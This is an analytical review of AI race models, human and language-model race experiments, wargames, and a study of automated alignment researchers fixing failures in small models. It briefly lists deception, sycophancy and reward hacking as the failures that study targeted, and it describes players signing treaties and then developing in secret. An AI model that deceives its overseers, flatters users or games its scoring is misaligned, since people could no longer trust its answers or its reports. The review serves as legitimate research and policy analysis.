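### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when teams' capabilities can range from 0 to 2. With that range, differences in ability can outweigh anything a team gains by dropping its precautions.

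| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting precautions would change who wins, but it knows that cutting them adds danger if it wins. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But knowing everyone's capabilities isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

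In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described real teams as close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers today can read each other's test scores within hours of a release, which puts them closer to the model's public-information case, where every team knows the others' capabilities.

### Why most industries don't race to the bottom

Aircraft makers and drug companies also compete fiercely and could save money by testing less, but they mostly don't sacrifice safety as the teams in the 2013 model do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for the harm they do, and regulators set minimum standards. All three make unsafe work expensive for the company that does it, whereas in the model, a team that causes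 a disaster loses only the prize.

These pressures may be too weak for AI, for reasons like those Trout gives about rare catastrophes. If so, companies face a collective action problem much like the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and her co-authors think companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if cheating gains them little, if being cheated does them little harm, and if everyone suffers when nobody cooperates. The last condition is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer creates and all bear. One of the 2026 models contradicts the intuition that a large enough shared hazard would make everyone more careful.

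### A shared catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if its AGI is aligned, takes the whole prize. If its AGI is misaligned, both countries suffer the same catastrophic loss.

Suppose a country loses 1 by deploying an AGI, which has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AGI is worth 5 to its owner, while a misaligned one ruins both countries, and each loses 10. A country that deploys first can expect to gain 2.5 from the chance of alignment, lose 5 from the risk of ruin, and lose 1 from deploying, for a total of −3.5. A country that lets its rival deploy faces the same risk of ruin with no chance of a gain, so it can expect −5. Both countries therefore want to deploy, although both expect a loss from doing so.

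If the loss from ruin is 100 instead of 10, the two figures are −48.5 and −50. Deploying first is still better by 1.5, because the risk of ruin is the same either way and cancels out. Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 12 when the loss from ruin is 10, and from 2 to 102 when it is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter the race, and only widens the range of prizes for which both sides make the mistake of racing. Tan says nuclear deterrence is different because a country that refrains from a first strike usually survives.

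This result assumes that waiting doesn't lower the risk, because the rival is certain to deploy a system that is no safer. If the rival were only 60% likely to deploy after a country held back, that country's expected payoff would be −3, compared with −3.5 if it deployed. The size of the catastrophe would also matter again. With ruin at −100, holding back is better even if the rival is 95% likely to deploy (−47.5 against −48.5). A shared catastrophe therefore fails to deter only a country that is almost sure that holding back won't reduce the risk.

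Tan partly accepts this. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can stably cooperate if the harm from misalignment would exceed the benefit of being first, but replies that it describes the situation before a race begins. His own model is about a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The distinction is fair, but it limits his result to the last moments of a race between players who have given up on cooperating. In his model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leading with following at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out the value of any time either country might gain.

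In the model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an additional reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals the cost of ruin multiplied by the difference in the chance of alignment. Suppose a developer gives itself a 60% chance of aligning AGI and its rival 50%. If the cost of ruin is 10, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If the cost of ruin is 100, the premium is 10. The developers who worry most about catastrophe and trust themselves most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

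Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could require whoever deploys first to put down a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Closing the region completely would take a deposit twice as large as the loss from ruin, which he admits nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help. Alternatively, the countries could agree in advance to share the prize. With the numbers above, the country that comes second would need about 45% of it when the loss from ruin is 10 and more than 49% when the loss is 100, leaving the winner with only slightly more than half.

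Both remedies need an authority that can enforce them. Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A broker would arrange for developers to share computing power or data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The deals would bring AGI closer, but if the research raised the chance of alignment quickly enough, the suicide region would disappear. The scheme works only if the research doesn't also make AI more capable, a condition that is hard to meet when alignment and capability researchers work on the same models.

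### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

They also find a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors teach, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the same reasoning as Tan's, except that here it depends on how crowded the market is.

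The critical size also determines whether restricting computing power helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but it can make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A government limit on chips might therefore do harm if it applied to three cautious companies but help if it applied to ten desperate ones.

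The three economists are fairly optimistic about promises. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The economists use this to explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to cut safety without making it fall behind. The explanation is plausible, but an executive who wanted to look responsible, or to burden smaller competitors, would make the same request.

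The decisive assumption is that safety and speed draw on one fixed budget. Firms would face a different choice if they could raise more money by showing that their systems were safe, or if safety work made their engineers faster.

### When two selfish firms slow down

In the models so far, developers make one choice and cannot change it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises steadily by itself, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) may grow with the distance. Each firm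 cares only about its own profits, which rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's does.

What happens depends on the size of the hazard:

- **Low hazard.** The firms race at full speed, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the threshold.
- **Intermediate hazard.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High hazard.** Racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

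Under the pacing strategy, roughly speaking, two firms that are level develop until they reach the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If one gets ahead, it stops at some distance above the threshold and waits until safety or its rival catches up, while the rival develops at full speed. If both are already too far above the threshold, they may race even though both are pacing, which is a reason to start pacing early.

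Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms develop at full speed, safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Both firms then do better by pacing together than by racing together if the hazard is more than 5% a year, because pacing halves their growth but avoids the disaster. Pacing may still be unstable, since each firm might do even better by racing alone. Patience, a higher hazard and faster safety progress all help make pacing stable, but safety progress nearly as fast as development doesn't by itself eliminate the racing equilibrium.

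The prospect of a shared catastrophe can restrain these firms, unlike Tan's countries, because the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses lowers the risk. A rival that overtook the leader would put its own profits at risk. This result depends on the generous assumptions that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and that it rises at the same speed whatever they do. In reality, much of the alignment research happens inside the firms, and a firm in a hurry can take computing power away from it, which would slow the threshold's rise when the firms most needed it.

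Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new systems. In this version of the model, a system becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival finds out and responds, so firms gain more by cheating and pacing is harder to sustain. The model probably understates the problem because it treats a hidden system as harmless until release, when a developer could already be using it to build its successor.

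This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, but teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating by speeding up, and each firm is less tempted to cheat if it knows the other will notice. Tan expects reliable inspection to calm a race while everyone is far from AGI, but a country that sees its rival about to succeed may rush to deploy something unsafe. So transparency seems to help if developers learn about each other early enough to respond in some way other than rushing.

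### How much faster a race is than a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models a takeoff period that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Available computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the developers choose.

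Danger rises with how capable the systems are and how quickly they improve, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, which takes time. A developer that goes slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends longer at each level with a dangerous system in use. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge reduces danger more than the longer exposure adds to it.

The three developers go faster than they would under a common rule, meaning a single research share that binds them all and maximises their joint payoff. They do so for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, and in the baseline a developer with a year's head start on two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. Second, a catastrophe at any of the companies wipes out all three, so a developer that speeds up puts the others at risk too, but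 it counts only its own loss.

Gan measures both effects by calculating how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, the delay must remove 0.25 percentage points of hazard, which just compensates the companies for getting their money a month later (they discount the future by 3% a year). A developer that counts only a third of the danger requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing developer accepts the delay only if it removes about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

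The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force alone and then both. The paper doesn't state a length for the second row, but its formula gives about 37 months.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
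| Speed wins no prize, but each counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that drop due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, so the contest appears to account for 91% of the drop. If each developer first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

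The order matters so much because each force multiplies the effect of the other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large, and the prize is by far the largest gain. A policy aimed at either force alone would therefore reduce the risk substantially. Strict liability for harm done to rivals would cut it by more than half even if the prize remained.

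When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe in the race instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if counted first, 20% if counted second, and 44% on average. At this lower risk, shared hazard matters slightly more on average than the contest. The paper's headline figure of over 90% is the highest of these estimates and does not represent the contest's share in general.

One developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the other two finish in about 20 months instead of 18, and the careful developer's chance of the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Still, 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, and its restraint does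 not make its rivals go faster. A company that cared more about the catastrophe than the prize might still choose restraint. The effect is in the same direction as the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect from a credible commitment, but it is less encouraging.

Better safety methods also lose some of their benefit because developers use part of the improvement to go faster. If all three developers put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 54%, whereas the same safety effort under a common rule would bring it to 4%. Gan therefore expects voluntary audits, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, to have little effect on speed.

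Complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of advancing the frontier they shared. Gan offers this as a benchmark rather than a plan, because real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

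The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members had chosen them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The speed of the race is therefore built into the model. The model adds a comparison by calculating that a common rule would slow such a race to 69 months.

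The comparison works only within a certain range. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes developers choose 50% speed. The same is true, for a simpler reason, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The companies' impatience and indifference to one another's losses are then enough to make them go at least that fast without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those figures are not for a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but anyone who accepted them for one could not attribute the race to the contest.

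Developers in this model also lose very little by waiting, because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and the common rule counts only the companies' own stakes. The rule leaves out patients who might have had a cure five years sooner, and everyone outside the companies whom a catastrophe would kill. Counting the patients would favor a shorter delay, and counting the potential victims a longer one. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, a much smaller improvement but perhaps a more realistic one.

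### A model in which states choose to stop

Roussel and colleagues disagree with the usual conclusion that self-interest leads to a race. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses is completely safe but slower. The main change from the 2013 model is that catastrophe can be much worse than losing, because the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning by any amount. The 2013 model caps enmity at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and leaves out teams that would consider it worse.

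In a simplified version of the model, two states are level, the winner takes a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races is sure to beat one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins safely 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 15%. Breaking the pause is therefore worth less than 0.5 if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. A state that thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will put that ratio much higher, so it would keep to a pause out of self-interest alone, provided the other state did too.

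The full model also includes the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has four possible outcomes. When both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. When neither does, both race. Between these extremes, either the two states are in a stag hunt, or the leading state pauses while the one behind races, because it could overtake the leader and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to hold back. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty does too, since a state that doubts it can win has less reason to race.

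The paper acknowledges that the conditions for a moratorium look limited at the moment, but argues that they are improving because people fear loss of control more than they did. It cites open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the players in the model are governments, which don't always share voters' fears. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its main technical weakness is the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. If some danger remained during a pause, for instance because a third country or a secret project carried on, pausing would be worth less.

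### What the models share and what nobody has measured

All of these models assume that being first is worth a lot, that a catastrophe would hurt every player, and that safety work slows a developer's progress or growth. The last assumption is often false for faults that customers notice, so the models apply mainly to faults that customers can't see.

The models also treat each country or company as a single rational actor with one set of preferences. They leave out people who misjudge the danger by accident, resign in protest, or race out of vanity. Experiments in which people play a development race can test some of these assumptions. The important quantities are harder to measure. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe are matters of opinion.

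The win-first view depends most on how much safety a month of delay adds. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate, however capable the current models are. If it didn't build up at all, a delay would only mean more months with a dangerous system, and even developers under a common rule would choose not to slow down. Somebody who believes that alignment research makes no progress until models are much stronger could therefore use these equations to argue for hurrying through the early part of the takeoff. Gan also leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends, on the assumption that an AI that surpasses every human scientist and is still under control could help align its successors. This assumption is one version of the claim that alignment can come later.

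## Experiments in which people and language models play a development race

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up paid volunteers online and had each pair play two companies racing to develop a technology. Neither of the two main predictions they registered in advance held. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task didn't take more risks in the race. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from exploratory analysis, so it is a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

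In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. Each player gets 2 points if both choose Unsafe and 1 point if both choose Safe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

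Only players who win or tie can be penalized for playing Unsafe. Their chance of losing everything they earned in the race is their share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player who wins after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps whatever they earned along the way.

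Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each over nine rounds, the game's expected length. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both of the higher risk levels, and 64% when the risk was 10%. One of the paper's captions reverses this difference. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two had played. The difference between this group and each of the others is only just statistically significant, and it disappears when they control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Nationality may matter because 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

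### Copying and falling behind

The clearest exploratory result is that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round by 0.607 (p = 0.002). If that player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one. Players copied Safe moves too, so a careful company might make its rival more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect this effect when a firm convincingly commits to going slowly.

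The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296, which would reduce a 50% chance to 43%. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in the full analysis, which accounts for the player's first move. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction is 0.238 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113).

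The effect also depends on the player's previous move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the coefficients add up to an increase of about 0.2 per step of lead, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may only be habit, since players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. But the title is still too strong, because the data suggest only that people who have been playing safely may become less careful if they fall behind.

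The two researchers had also registered a different statistical model, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that model, the effect of the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and the effect of position is 0.286 per step. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). The copying may still be real, because two players who keep provoking each other will raise their pair's general level, and the model's estimate of that level then includes some of their influence on each other. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the fullest analysis explains very little of the variation from one choice to the next.

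Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average, or about one and a half moves in a typical race. Under the rules, the winner is always the player who chose Unsafe more often, because both players have the same number of rounds and can go faster only by choosing it. The result therefore doesn't confirm that races select for recklessness. Real companies, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, also differ in capability, so the winner needn't be the least careful.

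### Language models in the same game

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against copies of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent replication. Most of the seven are small, cheap models, though the paper calls them frontier models.

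Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The next table shows how often people and the five OpenAI and Google models chose Unsafe at each level of risk. Its first row is a theoretical prediction from a simulated population whose members tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

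| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the players in the table behaves as the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation comes closer to the human results only when they weaken the link between a strategy's earnings and how often others copy it, and add more random switching. The Gemini models do become more cautious as the risk rises. GPT-5.4-nano plays differently from people, although its average is close to theirs.

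Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played safely at the middle level. Two players who could negotiate would agree to this pattern, because mutual Unsafe play gives both a higher payoff only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. People, who were playing against strangers and couldn't talk to them, were much less consistent.

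The main difference between the models and the people is that the models played more consistently. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. GPT-5-nano kept to three of them in 95% of its games, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. A rival's previous move best predicted what a person or Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move. An average over several copies of one model is therefore a poor guide to how a varied group of people, or a varied industry, would behave.

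A model's instructions can affect its play more than the game does. Telling a model that the executive whose role it was playing liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised its Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people's taste for risk was a trait measured beforehand, while the models' was an instruction repeated in every race. But it suggests that a researcher can get nearly any result from some of these models by changing a sentence in the prompt.

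It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 would probably do much better.

The races with three to five players used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence for or against the economists' prediction about crowded markets, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model,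 risk level and group size.

With no instructions about personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). With instructions to like risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). As with the human players, this could be because Unsafe moves are what put a company in the lead.

### Tabletop exercises

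Tabletop exercises control the rules less tightly than experiments in which players pick one of two buttons, but their players know more about AI and have more options. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams make policy, choose what research to fund and negotiate, and they can keep some moves secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of them included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to work in those fields.

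When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the endgame or tried to get someone else to pay for it. Some signed treaties and carried on in secret. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI (roughly AGI) together, someone commonly broke the agreement. Often more than one team reached that level on the final turn, so no single winner had a lead to use.

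In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy this AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Of all the results in these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a winner will stop, and it is discouraging for the win-first view, especially as many of the players already knew about the risks. But waiting on the last turn probably meant finishing without a victory, and there were no later turns in which players could benefit from having survived. Some players did agree to pause earlier, before reaching AGI, and the facilitators think those games often went better.

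In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from winning. Katzke and Futerman predict that real governments would do the same, but Rendall and colleagues doubt it. RAND, an American research institute, has run games on a similar question with people closer to government. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions from 2025 in which players, including some former senior security officials, advised an American president after China had developed a powerful AI for cyber operations. Many wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it, and several described this in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. They knew little about what the Chinese system could do, or even how advanced comparable American models were. RAND has since built another game, Breakwater, which *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China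 AI Rivalry* (2026) presents as a way to study when a country in an AI race might attack its rival.

Players who faced an economic crisis instead were not much keener on slowing down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 two-hour games about AI and the economy, run between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business leaders and policy researchers. Players worried that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China would make the United States less stable and that adopting it slowly would make the country lose ground, and they found no easy way to avoid both problems.

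Facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the paper relies mostly on the memories of three facilitators, who had also designed the game. Each wrote down what had struck them, and together they sorted the points into themes. As a result, the paper mostly reports that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", without a count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their own expectations could have influenced the play, since the facilitators decided what happened when a team tried something the rules didn't cover.

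The rules also push players towards a race. The designers wanted companies to get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, and they wanted to teach people about catastrophic risk. So the game can't show that a race is likely. It's better evidence of what people do once they believe they are in one, such as hiding research or leaving safety until last, though the victory conditions also encourage some of this behaviour.

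### How well volunteers can stand for companies

The biggest problem with the volunteer experiment as a model of AI development is that an Unsafe winner can lose only its own money, and the loser is safe. That is a reasonable model of a company that risks a ruinous recall by rushing out a product, but everyone would share the risk of an AI catastrophe, including the developers who lost the race.

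This changes the incentives, particularly at the highest risk. Suppose a player at the 90% level faces a rival who always chooses Unsafe. Also choosing Unsafe in every round gives the player an expected 7 points. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards gives about 17, because the player finishes half a step behind the rival and never faces the setback. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the same choices would give less than 2.

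People might be more or less careful in such a game. Some might hold back to avoid ruining a stranger, while others might reason like the countries in Tan's model and go for the prize anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their experiment leaves out shared harm. Changing one rule would let them study it and would make the results much more relevant to AGI.

The experiment differed from real AI development in other important ways. The volunteers could see their exact risk on the screen, which no AI developer can. They couldn't talk, make promises or inspect each other's work, and there was no regulator. No one could earn more than £5 in bonuses, and no player had a board, lawyers or employees who might refuse to go along. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more desperate to win, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

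The finding that players copy their rivals seems the most likely to apply to companies, because people do the same in many other repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. If companies behave similarly, one firm's shortcut could spread even if none of its competitors likes taking risks. But we can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect among companies from its size among volunteers, because a company can't see most of its rivals' safety decisions and may take months to respond to the ones it can see.

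The experiment also stops when the race ends, which is the moment that matters most to the win-first view. The players are then paid, and the winner never has to decide whether to use its lead for safety work. The winner also can't repair the damage from earlier Unsafe moves, because the computer draws the setback immediately. Someone who believes a winner would stop and fix its system could accept every result from the volunteers and the language models without changing their mind.

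## What experiments on AI models say about leaving alignment until late

The view that alignment can wait until the race is won depends on late fixes working and on AI systems supplying many of them quickly. Nobody can directly test whether a developer could align a superintelligence after winning, but researchers can try small versions of the problem on existing models. They can train a model to behave badly, try to remove the behavior later, and check what remains. They can also have AI systems do alignment research and see how good they are at it.

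### AI systems that do alignment research

The most encouraging result for people who want to wait comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Working at Anthropic and Berkeley, they built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how the developer scores a task, as the boat in the simulated race did).

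Four AI agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five automated researchers then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and put the score on a leaderboard, where the other four researchers could read the code and improve on it. The researchers weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method scored nothing if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

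The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. For example, training that raises a model's rate of good behaviour from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of it, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always did better in Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts another through long, awkward conversations to provoke bad behaviour. These extra checks are important because a model can improve on a test without improving in general, as happened when the automated researchers optimised for a single benchmark.

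Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen's team turned the ideas into code and scored them in the same way as the automated methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150.

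Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a way of dividing the work. The people had to submit their ideas untested, while the automated researchers could test an idea, see its score and revise it. The automated researchers' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities. Someone who could run one trial might have noticed the problem and fixed it.

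The headline numbers for deception overstate the difference between Claude and the people. Claude closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Another finding gives more support to leaving alignment to AI. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The automated researchers may therefore not need an experienced person to tell them where to start, but they did need earlier human work. Both groups read the same survey of human research, and on sycophancy 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People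 had also built many of the benchmarks that the automated researchers were optimising for. If the field had decided ten years ago to wait for better AI, that AI would have had less research to draw on and fewer benchmarks to optimise for.

The last experiment in the study most closely resembles the plan to win the race first and align the model later. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment score based on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, reached 72%.

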